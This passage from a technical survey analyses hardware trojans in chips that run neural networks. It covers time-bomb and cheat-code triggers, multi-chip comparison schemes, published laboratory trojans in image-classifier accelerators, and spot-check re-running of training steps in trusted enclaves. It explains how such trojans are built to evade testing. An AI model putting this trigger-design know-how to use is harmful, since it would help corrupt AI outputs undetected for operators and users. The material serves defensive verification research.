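The result is much worse with a single chip. The attacker can build a chip that answers its first T queries correctly and almost all later ones wrongly, so it is certain to pass any test of up to T queries. If the buyer runs a million tests and then uses the chip a billion times, at least 99.9% of the answers in service can be wrong. Keeping the number of tests secret doesn't help, because the attacker can set T to the largest number the buyer could have run.

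A buyer might record some of a chip's early answers and repeat the same inputs later to see whether the answers change. The chip in the proof passes this test by storing its first T inputs and always answering those correctly. Storing a million 16-byte inputs takes 16 megabytes of memory, which would be hard to hide on a small chip. The chip needs only a 20-bit counter if the buyer never repeats an input.

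The bomb works because the chip can store information. Chakraborty and colleagues also show that a single chip with T tests reaches the 1/T limit if the trojan has no memory.

Restricting the trojan in other ways can remove the limit altogether. Gałązka describes redesigned circuits that can be used without limit after a small, fixed set of tests, though the redesign makes the circuit up to 20 times larger. The guarantee covers only attackers who tamper with the values on the circuit's wires and keep its layout of gates and connections, so it doesn't cover an attacker who adds a counter.

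### What carries over to spot checks in service

Chakraborty and colleagues don't consider an operator who keeps trusted hardware running after deployment. Their argument is easy to extend to that case, but the result is an analysis and not one of their theorems.

The 1/T limit also applies to re-running if T counts all the checks so far, including tests before deployment and re-runs since. For example, re-running 0.1% of a billion daily requests brings T to about 100 million after 100 days. A trojan that fires on one request in 100 million still has a 37% chance of having escaped detection by then, and it will have given about a thousand wrong answers.

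The time-bomb theorem does not apply to spot checks. It relies on the trusted checks ending before the bomb goes off. Spot checks never end, so they soon catch a bomb that corrupts everything from some date on.

Spot checks also don't need random inputs, because the operator randomly chooses which computations to re-run. But they require a trusted machine that can do everything the chip does in service, whereas the master in the game only has to pass inputs along and compare answers.

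### Two untrusted chips

Without trusted hardware to repeat the work, the master can still compare untrusted chips with each other, but some part of the device must be trusted. Gałązka cites a proof in *Private Circuits III* (Dziembowski, Faust and Standaert, 2016) that no protection is possible if the attacker makes every part of the device.

In the simplest two-chip design, the buyer tests the first chip on a random number of inputs below T and doesn't test the second. In service, the master sends every input to both chips and stops at the first disagreement. This works against time bombs because the tests advance only the first chip's counter. Suppose both chips are set to go wrong after a million queries, and the first has already been through 400,000 tests. In service, it will go wrong 400,000 queries before the second, and the master will stop at its first wrong output. The attacker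 could set the second chip to go wrong earlier, but would have to guess the number of tests.

Chakraborty and colleagues prove that this design reaches the 1/T limit, up to a constant factor, against any trojan whose only memory is a counter. But the constant is large. With the values in their proof, which they did not try to optimise, a million tests guarantee that the attacker has less than a 50% chance of corrupting 0.14% of the answers undetected. If the buyer wants that chance below 5%, the guaranteed limit on wrong answers rises to 38%. The theorem is therefore better evidence of how security grows with T than of how secure the design is at any practical T.

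Cheat codes defeat this design. The attacker gives both chips the same set of triggers, again about 1/T of all inputs, and builds them to give wrong answers permanently after receiving one. The tested chip has at least a 37% chance of passing. In service, both chips receive the first trigger at the same time, and from then on they give the same wrong answers.

A second design sends most inputs to only one of the two chips, chosen at random, and sends a small random share to both for comparison. For T tests, the best share is around 1/√T, which is one input in a thousand for a million tests. The first trigger probably reaches only one chip, which then goes wrong alone and will disagree with the other at the next comparison. The attack succeeds only if the first trigger arrives in a compared input or the second chip also meets a trigger before the next comparison. Each has a probability of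 roughly one in a thousand. A time bomb has similar odds, because it succeeds only if the tests end so close to the millionth query that the first chip's bomb goes off before any comparison.

This design is much like a spot check with a second untrusted chip in place of the trusted hardware, and it adds only 0.1% to the work. Chakraborty and colleagues suspect that these two attacks are essentially the best available, but the design's security is a conjecture. Comparing more inputs wouldn't necessarily make it safer, because every compared input exposes both chips to a possible trigger at once. More re-runs are always better with trusted hardware, which doesn't have this trade-off.

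### Twelve chips

The design for which Chakraborty and colleagues have a full proof needs twelve chips, in three groups of four. The buyer tests six of them, each on the same randomly chosen number of inputs. In service, the master handles three independent inputs at a time and sends each to four chips. A coin flip decides which chips share an input. The master compares the four answers to each input and stops if any differ.

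The coin flip deals with cheat codes. Chip 1 always receives the first input, and the coin decides whether chip 2 or chip 3 receives it too. If a trigger makes chips 1 and 2 answer wrongly from then on, chip 1's answer will differ from chip 3's as soon as the coin pairs them.

The proof rules out all successful attacks on the twelve-chip design by showing that any such attack could be turned into one where trojans with only a counter defeat the simple two-chip design. The earlier theorem shows that this is impossible. The twelve-chip design therefore reaches the 1/T limit, up to a constant, against every trojan that the game allows.

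If the master returns only one answer per round, each answer takes twelve chip runs. Because the design is symmetric, the master can return answers for all three inputs, which reduces this to four runs per answer. Chakraborty and colleagues call the construction "not really practical". They hope that two chips are enough, since the time-bomb theorem rules out using only one.

### Do training and chat traffic meet the conditions?

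The proofs require independent inputs and a function with no evolving state, meaning that the correct answer may not depend on earlier inputs.

Independence matters because the coin flip works only if a few ordinary inputs follow the first trigger. Suppose triggers are rare overall but come in bursts. The first one sets off chips 1 and 2. If the next input is also a trigger, it can set off chip 3 before the master has compared chip 3 with chip 1 on an ordinary input. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest informally that it may be enough if no recognisable kind of input is both rare (a share of about 1/T or less) and likely to arrive twice in a row. Evolving state is a problem because the chips receive different inputs, so if earlier inputs affected later answers, honest chips would disagree too.

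Training fails the second condition, because each step changes the weights. Treating the weights as part of each step's input would leave the chip with no state to carry forward, but these inputs would be far from independent, because the weights change only slightly between steps. A trojan triggered by some pattern in the weights might stay inactive for the first 90,000 steps and then activate in thousands of steps in a row. Shuffled training examples come much closer to independent draws.

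Chat traffic fits the theorem somewhat better. Chakraborty and colleagues allow inputs that share a fixed secret, such as an encryption key, so the fixed weights of a finished model should be acceptable too. The requests are a problem because chat software normally resends the earlier part of a conversation with each new message, so a rare phrase in the first message returns in all the later ones. Many systems also save time by keeping intermediate results from earlier turns, which is a form of evolving state. An operator could recompute those results and shuffle requests from many users across many chips. This would bring the traffic closer to what the theorem needs, but it wouldn't stop an attacker from sending the same trigger a hundred times in a row.

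### Hiding the input from the chip

A chip can't react to a cheat code it never receives, and Dziembowski and colleagues use this to drop the requirement of random inputs. Their master splits each input into shares that look random. To hide a string of bits x, for example, it can draw a random string r, then give r to one device and x XOR r to another. Each share on its own is random, but XORing the two gives back x. In the full method, three devices compute on the shares together, none of them can recover the input on its own, and the master combines their results.

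Each device receives only uniformly random numbers, both in tests and in service, so it cannot distinguish a test from real use, and an attacker who controls the real input cannot pass a cheat code to it. A trigger can still depend on the number of operations so far. To limit this risk, the buyer tests a group of three devices a random number of times between 1 and t and then uses the group only n times. A trigger set for a particular count does harm only if that count falls among the n uses right after the tests. This happens for at most n of the t possible test lengths, so the probability of harm is at most n/t.

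Dziembowski and colleagues then take λ such groups, test each for its own random length, and let the master return the majority answer. The attacker now needs about half the groups to go wrong within the same n uses. Bronchain, Dassy and colleagues (2018), in *Implementing Trojan-Resilient Hardware from (Mostly) Untrusted Components Designed by Colluding Manufacturers*, give the resulting bound on the probability of a wrong answer:

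(4n/t)^⌈λ/2⌉

The brackets around λ/2 mean rounding up. With up to a million tests, a thousand uses and five groups (15 devices), the bound is 0.004³, or about one in 16 million. Dziembowski and colleagues call this testing amplification because each further pair of groups multiplies the bound by 4n/t. All the devices can come from the same dishonest manufacturer.

Bronchain and colleagues built one group from four cheap reprogrammable chips, three untrusted ones and a master, on a $120 board. The group encrypted data with the standard AES cipher at up to 2.4 megabits per second. For a version with faster connections, they project that 13 groups costing $640 could encrypt a gigabit of data after seven days of testing, with an error probability of at most 2^(−89). The trusted master would need the equivalent of 337 logic gates, compared with 2,400 for a very compact AES circuit. But the week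 of testing would cover only about half a minute of use, the time needed to encrypt a gigabit at the projected speed.

That ratio can make sense for a military radio that encrypts a few short messages, but not for an AI service. The number of tests must be far larger than the number of uses, and every test needs a known correct answer. A trusted machine able to supply those answers could have done the real work many times over. Communication would be another obstacle, because the devices have to exchange data whenever they multiply two hidden numbers, and this exchange was already the bottleneck for AES. The method also needs exact arithmetic, while AI chips mostly use rounded floating-point numbers.

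Verifiable computation avoids the limit on the number of uses. The chip attaches a short mathematical proof to each answer, and the master checks it. According to Chakraborty and colleagues, this catches practically every wrong answer without testing the chip beforehand, but the chip does much more work to produce the proofs and the trusted master is more complex. A trojan can also stop the service at any time by supplying a bad proof.

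Waksman and Sethumadhavan had proposed cheaper ways of keeping triggers from a chip in *Silencing Hardware Backdoors* (2011). They match one measure to each type of trigger and report an average slowdown of less than 1% on standard processor benchmarks:

- Power resets stop time bombs. If a component ran for a certain number of cycles in testing without trouble, the system cuts its power before it reaches that number in service, and any counter starts again from zero. The system has to save and restore the component's legitimate data each time. A counter in memory that survives a power cut defeats the measure, and so does a date that arrives as part of the input.
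- Data obfuscation stops cheat codes that consist of a single value. For a part that only stores or moves data, the system can scramble the data on the way in and unscramble it on the way out. A part that computes has to give a usable result from scrambled data, and few functions allow this.
- Reordering stops cheat codes that consist of a sequence of harmless-looking events. The system changes the order of the events or inserts dummy ones. It can do this only where the order doesn't affect the result, and it does nothing against a trigger that fits into one event.

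Bronchain and colleagues note that input scrambling originally worked only for specialised cryptographic functions. In a later paper, Bronchain, Faust and colleagues judged such preventive measures ad hoc and useful only against weak trojans.

Some of this could still be useful for AI chips. An operator can restart a chip between saved copies of a model during training, and can shuffle the order of requests with almost no overhead. The operator can also scramble the inputs to a layer's main matrix multiplication, because W(x + r) = Wx + Wr. The operator adds random noise r to the activations x, has the suspect chip multiply the sum by the weights W, and subtracts Wr from the result. But a trusted machine has to compute Wr first, which takes as much computation as Wx, so this helps only if the trusted machine does it in advance, when it would otherwise be idle. The chip also still receives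 the weights, so a trigger that depends on the model would work as before.

### Triggers that sometimes leave the answer correct

A trojan can fire without causing an error. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Hardware Trojans Design* (Haider, Jin and van Dijk, 2016) gives an example with a half adder, a small circuit that adds two bits, A and B. Its sum output should be 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are equal. The trojan fires when the bits are equal and replaces the sum with B. The output is then wrong if both bits are 1, but correct if both are 0. When these two cases are equally likely, half of the firings cause no error.

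Haider and colleagues call this share α. Their model describes a trojan by four parameters:

| Parameter | Meaning | Effect on detection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| d | Number of wires whose combined state activates the payload | A larger d leaves more combinations to search |
| t | Clock cycles between the trigger and its effect on the output | A short test may end too early |
| α | Probability that the output is correct although the trojan has fired | Comparing outputs misses these firings |
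| l | How far apart the trigger wires are in the circuit | A search of neighbouring wires may miss them |

In spot checks, the share of corrupted units can be smaller than the trigger rate because of α. If a trojan fires at most once per unit of work, the share is q(1 − α), and the chance of catching it over N units is about 1 − exp(−spq(1 − α)N). At α = 99%, a trojan that fires on one unit in 10,000 corrupts only one in a million. This has limited benefit for the attacker, because the firings that escape did no harm.

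A whole training step or inference request also contains so many operations that a trojan could fire many times within it. If it fires 1,000 times and each firing independently has a 99% chance of being harmless, the chance that all of them are harmless is about 0.004%. A high α therefore hides a trojan much better in tests of small circuits than in re-runs of large units of work.

Some detection tools look for parts of a circuit that never become active, so an attacker might want a trojan to fire once during testing and leave the answer correct. Haider and colleagues point out that the attacker also wants the trojan to cause errors in service, so a very high α is not ideal either. They describe a trojan that uses a small counter to fire on the 14th clock cycle. All of its wires switch on and off normally before then, so a tool that examines one wire at a time finds nothing suspicious. When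 the trojan fires, only the combination of values on two particular wires is new (d = 2).

*Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Hardware Trojans Detection* (Haider, Jin and colleagues, 2014) introduced HaTCh (Hardware Trojan Catcher), the detection method that goes with this model. HaTCh first runs a circuit design on many test inputs and lists the combinations of wire values that never occur. It then adds circuitry that raises an alarm if one of those combinations occurs when the chip is in use. If no test included the input that triggers a trojan, the alarm would go off the first time somebody used that input.

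HaTCh repeats the learning phase to guard against harmless firings in testing, and keeps every combination that was missing from at least one round. A trojan goes undetected only if it fires harmlessly in all k rounds, which has a probability of at most α^k. Getting this below one in a million takes 20 rounds at α = 50% and about 1,380 at α = 99%.

The proof applies to trojans within chosen limits on d, t and α, in circuits whose correct output is exactly predictable. If the specification tolerates small random deviations, a trojan can hide its payload in them. *HaTCh* (van Dijk, Haider and colleagues, 2017) also lists several statistical assumptions, including that the test inputs closely resemble the real ones. It estimates that the work grows as (2n²)^d for a circuit with n wires. With 10,000 wires, that is 200 million for d = 1 and 4 × 10^16 for d = 2. The method needs the circuit's list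 of gates and has to add its alarms before manufacture, so a buyer of finished AI chips cannot use it. It also does not cover a trojan that the foundry inserts afterwards.

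## How often trojans built in laboratories fire

The proofs cover the worst trojan an attacker could design. Researchers have also built or simulated specific trojans for AI chips. They report in detail how a trojan affects a network's answers when it fires, but much less about how often it would fire in service, because the experimenters supply the trigger. Their measurements are more useful for estimating the sensitivity, which for these trojans depends heavily on what the operator compares.

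Four designs cover the main kinds of trigger, and all attack image classifiers. A classifier labels a picture with the class that gets the highest logit, or score. *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (Clements and Lao, 2018) simulates a trojan that recognises one chosen picture by the numbers that picture produces inside the network. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) designs one that fires when any picture contains a small planted pattern. *Evil from Within* (Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, 2023) presents a trojan that replaces some of the weights whenever the chip runs one particular model. The trojan in *FINN-Tro* (Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut, 2026) uses a count of inferences as its trigger, where one inference is one classified picture.

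| Work | Trigger | Platform | Added circuitry | When it fires |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clements and Lao | One chosen picture | Software simulation | No circuit built | On that picture |
| Amgain and colleagues | A planted pattern of 3×3 pixels | Circuit design for a 45-nanometre process | Up to 0.1% more area, 3.4% more power (estimates) | On 93–100% of pictures with the pattern |
| Warnecke and colleagues | One particular model | Xilinx accelerator on a reprogrammable chip | 0.24% | On every run of that model |
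| Ahmed and colleagues | A count | Reprogrammable chip on a PYNQ-Z1 board | Up to 6.7% more lookup tables, 7.5% more flip-flops | On every fifth inference, or on all from the fifth on |

Lookup tables and flip-flops are the small logic blocks and one-bit memories that make up a reprogrammable chip. The percentages depend a lot on the size of the rest of the accelerator. Amgain and colleagues' circuit is the same size for every network they tried, and it used at most 0.05% of the power except in one very compact accelerator.

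### A pattern in the input

Clements and Lao's trojan monitors the values that enter one layer of the network and changes the output of a few of that layer's neurons, each of which computes one number. Clements and Lao used seven-layer networks for two standard collections of small pictures, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs in ten classes). In one MNIST experiment, altering about two of the 5,880 neurons in the fifth layer was enough to give the chosen picture a wrong label.

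The trojaned networks gave the same labels as the clean ones on every test picture. Clements and Lao describe the trigger rate as extremely low, which is probably right, but each test collection has only about 10,000 pictures. By the rule of three, the trojans could still change up to 3 labels in 10,000.

A circuit that recognises one whole picture is of limited use to an attacker, who may not be able to reproduce that picture exactly. Amgain and colleagues wanted a pattern that works in any picture, so they moved most of the recognition into the model. They altered the weights so that up to three neurons produce unusually large values when the pattern is present. The added circuit only has to detect those values and then raise the score of the attacker's class.

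Neither half has much effect without the other. On ordinary hardware, the altered models assigned at most 0.6% of the patterned pictures to the attacker's class. With the trojan present, this rose to 100% when the circuit monitored one neuron and to 93–100% when it monitored three. The tests included networks for ImageNet, an image collection with 1,000 classes.

A 1% spot check has a 0.93% to 1% chance of catching the trojan each time the trigger pattern appears. If one picture in a million contains the pattern, the check will first catch the trojan after roughly 100 million pictures on average. The paper cannot give a trigger rate for chips in service, because the attacker decides how often the pattern appears.

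The trojan could also fire by accident, which would help the operator. Amgain and colleagues found the same accuracy on ordinary pictures with and without the trojan circuit. But they give most of these accuracies to one decimal place, so accidental firings on almost one picture in a thousand might not show up. They argue that such firings are unlikely, since an ordinary picture would have to contain something very similar to the pattern. With three neurons, all three values would also have to be large at once.

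The chance of an accidental match depends on the pictures. Amgain and colleagues describe an earlier design, by Ye and colleagues, that compares 72 bits of the input with a stored value. Random bits would match about once in 5 × 10^21 attempts. But real pictures are far from random, and if the stored value represented plain white, an overexposed sky would match it repeatedly.

An attacker can also make the trigger rarer by combining conditions. In one test by Amgain and colleagues, the attack always succeeded when a picture contained both of two patterns and never when it contained only one. If each pattern appeared independently in one picture in 10,000, both would appear together in one in 100 million. Re-running a random 1% of pictures would then take ten billion pictures on average to catch the trojan firing.

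### Which weights the re-run uses

*HAMLOCK* alters the model as well as the chip, so the result of a spot check depends on which version of the model the trusted machine runs. Amgain and colleagues consider two ways a victim could end up with the altered weights.

In one scenario, the victim downloads an already altered model from a public site. The trusted machine and the chip both run the altered weights, so their outputs match on ordinary pictures and differ only when the trojan fires. The chance of catching the trojan is therefore the one calculated above.

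In the other, the victim trains a clean model and sends it to the chip's manufacturer, who alters it before loading it. If the trusted machine runs the victim's original, the two machines will label some ordinary pictures differently. The drop in accuracy gives the minimum share of pictures affected. One CIFAR-10 network fell from 92.9% to 91.2% accuracy when altered, so at least 1.7% of the pictures must have changed label. Re-running a random 1% of the pictures would find such a mismatch within about 5,900 pictures on average, even if nobody ever showed the pattern. For an ImageNet network that fell from 71.6% to 68.8%, it would take about 3,600. One of the MNIST networks had 99.1% accuracy both before and after, so its accuracy gives no minimum.

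These mismatches can also have an innocent cause. Manufacturers often convert a model to a more compact number format to suit the chip, and this changes some labels too. In tests by Warnecke and colleagues, conversion to 8-bit numbers lowered accuracy by about three percentage points even without a trojan. An operator who asks the manufacturer for the converted model, to make the comparison fair, may receive the altered weights, and the comparison would then not reveal the trojan. It would be better for the operator to convert the original model with tools from someone else. Reading the weights back out of the finished hardware would show whether they had been altered, but Amgain and colleagues consider this practically impossible.

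### A trojan that fires on every run

Warnecke and colleagues put their trojan into a commercial accelerator design that ran a network for recognising traffic signs. The trojan is inactive until the attacker loads a list of replacement weights, which can happen long after the chip leaves the factory. From then on, the chip replaces 30 of the roughly 44,000 weights (about 0.07%) in the last layer whenever it runs the traffic-sign network, but it runs other models normally.

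With the replaced weights, the network classified stop signs as right-of-way signs in 78% of pictures containing a certain patch, which covered 6.25% of the picture. Accuracy on pictures without the patch stayed at about 94%, much the same as for the 8-bit model without the trojan.

The hardware trojan replaces the weights on every run of the target network, so its trigger rate for that network is 100%. The patch, which may appear in one picture in a million or never, does not trigger the hardware trojan. Re-running an ordinary picture would reveal the replacement only if the new weights change anything in the output.

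Warnecke and colleagues report labels and not logits, but the arithmetic goes a long way towards an answer. Each logit is a weighted sum of the activations that enter the last layer. If the trojan changes a weight by δ and the activation it multiplies is a, the logit changes by

δ × a

Suppose δ is 0.2, a is 1.5, and the picture shows a speed-limit sign. The score for "right of way" might then rise from 2.0 to 2.3 while the score for the speed limit stays at 9.0, so the label is still correct even though one logit is wrong.

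The logits stay the same only if all the affected activations are zero, the changes cancel exactly, or the chip's rounding removes them. Zeros are common because networks of this type normally set negative activations to zero. But most of the changed weights feed a single class's score, and each activation has only one weight per class, so the changes involve many different activations. It seems unlikely that all of them would be zero on most ordinary pictures. Nobody has published a measurement of this, though, and the attack concentrates on neurons that respond to the patch.

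### Comparing labels or comparing logits

Re-running a random 1% of pictures and comparing the logits catches this trojan after an average of 100 pictures if the logits differ on every ordinary picture, or 1,000 if they differ on only one in ten. The operator can catch it this way even if nobody ever shows the patch.

Comparing labels is much less sensitive, since a label changes only when a different class gets the highest score. If this happened on one ordinary picture in a thousand, detection would take 100,000 pictures on average. The true share is unknown. Nearly equal accuracy doesn't mean that the labels match, because some wrong labels may have become right while some right ones became wrong. If no labels change on ordinary pictures, the operator has to rely on the patched ones, each of which gives a 0.78% chance of detection.

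Warnecke and colleagues suggest comparing many of the chip's outputs with those of the original 8-bit model in software. They say this would reveal differing predictions but not the patch that causes the dangerous ones. That would be enough for an operator who only wants to know whether to trust the chip. The 8-bit model uses whole numbers, which, unlike floating-point numbers, add up to the same total in any order, so the comparison can require an exact match if the software copies the chip's rounding rules.

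The operator also has to keep the right logits (class scores). Most of the replaced weights feed one class's score, so a record of only the winning score would usually miss the change when another class wins. Keeping the scores of all 43 sign classes would take very little storage. Keeping the probabilities that software commonly computes from the scores would also work in principle, because they add up to 100% and raising one lowers the others, although possibly by too little to notice.

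Comparing logits would not give the same advantage against *HAMLOCK* when both machines run the altered weights, because its circuit doesn't change the logits until the pattern appears. The comparison helps mainly when a trojan often makes small changes that rarely affect the label. Against the trojan of Warnecke and colleagues, it helps only once the attacker has loaded the replacements.

### A count of inferences

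Ahmed and colleagues modified FINN, open-source software that turns a trained network into a circuit for a reprogrammable chip. Their version added a trojan to the circuit without changing the trained network. FINN's own verification didn't find the trojan because the check runs a single input and then resets the circuit, so the trojan's counter never reached five, the count needed to trigger it.

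The trojan fires on every fifth inference in periodic mode, and on the fifth and every later inference in persistent mode. Ahmed and colleagues tried three payloads in each mode. One greatly raises the score of the class "3", one swaps the scores of two classes, and one lowers the score of "3". The table gives the results for their MNIST network, which had 93.0% accuracy without a trojan. The last two columns are calculated from those results for a 1% check of the periodic mode.

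| Payload | Accuracy, periodic | Accuracy, persistent | Firings that change the label | Average wait when comparing labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raise one score | 76.2% | 10.1% | at least 83% | at most 600 inferences |
| Swap two scores | 89.7% | 74.7% | at least 18% | at most 2,700 |
| Lower one score | 91.4% | 84.3% | at least 8.6% | at most 5,800 |

The minimum shares come from the loss of accuracy in persistent mode. For example, swapping two scores lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points, so at least 18% of the labels changed. Labels stay correct for most digits because the payload swaps the scores of only two.

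An operator who compares logits should detect all three payloads equally well, since each changes at least one logit almost every time it fires. The trojan fires on one inference in five and the operator re-runs one in 100, so the operator catches it after 500 inferences on average, 100 of which it corrupts. Comparing labels instead could make the wait more than ten times as long for the payload that lowers one logit.

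In persistent mode, a spot check first catches the trojan about 100 inferences after it starts, if the operator compares logits. With the strongest payload, a spot check would hardly be necessary, because people would notice that the classifier labels every input a 3. They might mistake the effects of the milder payloads for those of a poor model.

If the operator did not choose inferences at random, it could miss the periodic trojan completely. For example, if it re-ran inferences 1, 101, 201 and so on, it would never check a multiple of five.

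Five was a convenient number for a demonstration. Ahmed and colleagues point out that an attacker could choose a larger one. If the trojan fires on every millionth inference, a 1% check that compares logits catches it after 100 million inferences on average. How long that takes depends on the speed of the work:

- The MNIST network classified about 738,000 pictures a second on the board, so at that rate the wait would be a little over two minutes.
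- The larger CIFAR-10 network managed 1,995 a second, which makes the wait about 14 hours.
- A camera system that classifies 30 pictures a second would need 39 days of continuous use.

An accuracy test on 10,000 pictures would probably miss this trojan altogether, and at worst for the attacker would show one extra error.

### One trigger with lasting effects

An attacker can combine a rare trigger with a payload that never switches off. In *Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*, Raptis, Kling and colleagues (2025) designed such a trojan for networks whose neurons communicate through brief pulses. After one specially made input, a chosen neuron keeps sending pulses even when later inputs arrive. The excess pulses disturb the network's decisions.

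A spot check can't detect the trojan until that input arrives, after which the trojan can affect every inference. If the faulty neuron visibly changes the output on half of the later inputs, re-running 1% of inferences catches the trojan after 200 inferences on average. This is a bad design for an attacker who wants to keep corrupting answers unnoticed, but it makes more sense for one who wants to disable a system at a chosen moment and doesn't mind the victim soon finding out.

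Raptis and colleagues ran their whole dataset through the network and chose a trigger pattern that never occurred in it. This makes accidental firing less likely, but the rule of three can't be applied to the pattern's absence, because they chose the pattern for being absent. One of their datasets contained only 1,341 recordings of hand and arm gestures. Estimating the accidental trigger rate would require new recordings that weren't used to choose the pattern.

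### Re-running only the last layer

The payloads built by Amgain, Warnecke, Ahmed and their colleagues all act in the last layer or directly on its scores. An operator could re-run that layer alone if they had the activations entering it. For the traffic-sign network, this takes about 44,000 multiplications per picture, compared with billions for the whole network. The operator could then check every picture instead of 1%, and would catch even a single use of a cheat code if it changed the scores.

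Whether the activations are available depends on the accelerator. The Xilinx design writes each layer's results to memory that it shares with the main processor, where other software could copy them. In a circuit generated by FINN, the results flow from one layer to the next inside the chip, so the operator would need a modified design to read them.

This shortcut would also be easy to evade. Clements and Lao tried their payload in each of the seven layers, and it achieved the attacker's goal in at least 95% of cases in every one. A designer who expected operators to check the last layer would put the payload in an earlier one. Still, the check takes so little computation that it may be worth running alongside a random sample of complete inferences.

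### From image classifiers to real traffic

None of these researchers measured how often their trojan would fire in real traffic. *SenTrojan* (2026), a paper on sensors, comes closer. It defines a false trigger rate, the share of laboratory trials in which a trojan activates although nobody has sent the trigger signal. A similar rate for AI chips would be easy to measure without building a chip. Researchers could run a large log of ordinary requests through the model and count how often the trigger condition holds. This would show how often the trojan would fire by accident. No log of past requests can predict how often attackers would trigger it deliberately, because that depends on what they send.

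The hardware in these studies also differs greatly from data-centre hardware. Amgain and colleagues exclude general-purpose processors and graphics cards and concentrate on custom chips for small devices. Warnecke and colleagues argue that their trojan would carry over to chips such as Google's TPU, whose architecture they describe as similar to that of the Xilinx accelerator. That seems plausible for the circuit itself, but an attacker would have more trouble ensuring that the right part of the model reaches it. On an accelerator that runs many models, software assigns each neuron to a part of the chip, and Amgain and colleagues assume that the attacker controls this software too. An operator who uses independent software might therefore unknowingly disrupt the trigger.

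Ahmed and colleagues cite a 2026 article in *IEEE Micro* by Dharavath and colleagues on trojans in accelerators for transformers, the type of network used in current language models. They list it among recent attacks that cause severe losses of accuracy with very little added hardware. However, a loss of accuracy does not measure how often a trojan fires.

A classifier usually runs once per request, while a language model runs about once for each token (a word or word fragment) of its reply. Suppose that a chip handles one request at a time, replies average 500 tokens, and a trojan fires on every millionth run. The trojan then affects one request in 2,000. If the operator re-runs 1% of requests in full and detects every error in them, they will first catch the trojan after 200,000 requests on average, compared with 100 million for a classifier with the same trojan. A trojan that replaces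 weights on every run would give the operator about 500 chances per reply to detect it. Comparing only the text would miss many of the errors, because a changed logit often leaves the choice of token the same.

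## Experiments with re-running sampled training steps

Several groups have repeated sampled parts of real training runs and compared the results. None of them used a chip with a hardware trojan. Instead, they altered the training in software to imitate a dishonest company or cloud provider, then measured what the checks caught and how much overhead they added. This is a fair way to test the comparison, because a wrong gradient looks the same whatever produced it, but it is much weaker evidence of how often a trojan would fire or what its designer would want it to do.

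### Checking a GPU from a trusted processor

The most detailed of these studies, by Ge and colleagues, covers differentially private training, which limits how much any one person's record can influence the finished model. At each step, the program caps the length of each record's gradient at a set value (the clipping length), averages the gradients and adds random noise. The noise makes the model less accurate, so a company might be tempted to leave it out.

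Their system divides each step between an untrusted graphics processor (GPU) and a trusted execution environment on the server's main processor:

1. The GPU computes the clipped and averaged gradient and sends it to the TEE.
2. The TEE rejects the gradient if it is longer than the clipping length. This takes little time, so it happens on every step.
3. The TEE makes a secret random draw and, with probability p, puts the step in a queue for re-running.
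4. The TEE adds the noise and updates its own copy of the weights. It then sends the GPU the random seed of the noise, so that the GPU can make the same update.
5. Meanwhile, other processes inside the TEE work through the queue and recompute the gradients. The TEE certifies the finished model only if every check passes.

The random draw that decides whether to re-run a step happens after the gradient arrives, so a trojan in the GPU cannot behave differently on the steps that will be re-run. The official weights stay inside the TEE, and a trojan can affect them only through the gradient, whose length is capped by clipping at each step. In ordinary training, the GPU stores and updates the weights itself, so a trojan could corrupt the weights and their updates directly.

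Asvadishirehjini and colleagues had built a similar system in 2020. To speed up the re-runs, they used an old method for checking a matrix multiplication without repeating it. To test whether A × B = C, the checker picks a random vector r, computes A × (B × r), and compares the result with C × r. For N × N matrices, this takes roughly N² operations instead of N³. If C is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ, assuming exact arithmetic. The method made re-runs about 2.2 times faster for one family of image networks and 1.2 times faster for another.

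### What the checks cost

Ge and colleagues timed their system on one GPU and a 64-core TEE. They fine-tuned two sizes each of GPT-2, a text generator, and RoBERTa, a text classifier, training only a small set of added weights. They also trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10. All of these models are tiny by current standards. The last column of the table is calculated from p.

| Model | Steps re-run (p) | Added time | Time if everything runs in the TEE | Chance of catching 50 corrupted steps |
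| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 10% | 4.4–6.9% | 8.3–9.2 times as long | 99.5% |
| GPT-2 | 15% | 11.7–17.7% | same | 99.97% |
| RoBERTa | 10% | 10.8–14.9% | 8.0–9.0 times as long | 99.5% |
| RoBERTa | 15% | 24.1–30.2% | same | 99.97% |
| Image classifier | 2% | 13.0% | 20 times as long | 64% |
| Image classifier | 5% | 30.6% | same | 92% |

The added time at p = 10% is surprisingly low because the main processor re-runs steps while the GPU carries on training, so most of this work causes no delay. It still adds roughly 80–92% to the machine time, since the TEE takes eight to nine times as long per step and re-runs a tenth of the steps. The operator therefore has to provide a 64-core server for each GPU and keep it busy. At p = 15%, the processor can no longer keep up with the larger models, and the GPU has to wait.

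The times for training entirely inside the TEE are extrapolations. Those for the language models are based on five timed steps. The other times cover one pass through the data for the language models and a few hundred steps for the image classifier.

### Why the system tolerates fewer than 50 corrupted steps

If each step has a p = 10% chance of being re-run, a trojan that corrupts ten steps escapes detection 35% of the time. Ge and colleagues accept this because the attacks they tried achieved little by corrupting so few steps.

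The attacker in these experiments is a company that secretly trains a second model without any noise. On a chosen number of steps, the company sends the TEE a forged gradient that pushes the official model towards the secret one. The experiments covered three ways of choosing the target, and the attacker could pick the most effective moments in the run. With 50 forged steps, accuracy or text quality improved by less than one point on every task except the classification of shopping records, where the gain was about 2.3 points. Excluding the shopping task, 50 steps are between 0.33% and 1% of a run.

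However, the result depends on the settings. On CIFAR-10, 120 forged steps out of 5,000 hardly helped the attacker when the privacy setting was strict, but raised accuracy from 72% to 85% when it was looser.

A theorem in the same paper gives a much darker picture of what a few steps can do to privacy. Differential privacy measures the possible loss of privacy by a number ε, and smaller is better. If a run has T steps and N records, and the attacker corrupts M steps, then ε grows in the worst case to ε′, where

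ε′/ε ≈ √(1 + (M/T) × (4N² − 1))

One of the GPT-2 runs had 42,061 records and 6,570 steps. In a run of this size, a single corrupted step multiplies ε by about 1,000, and 50 corrupted steps multiply it by about 7,300. The paper mentions factors in the hundreds, which would also leave no useful guarantee.

The factor is so large because the worst-case attacker devotes each corrupted step to one person. In honest training, a person's record affects only the few steps that use it, and it contributes a small part of the average in each. A forged gradient can point one way if the person's record is in the data and the opposite way if it is not.

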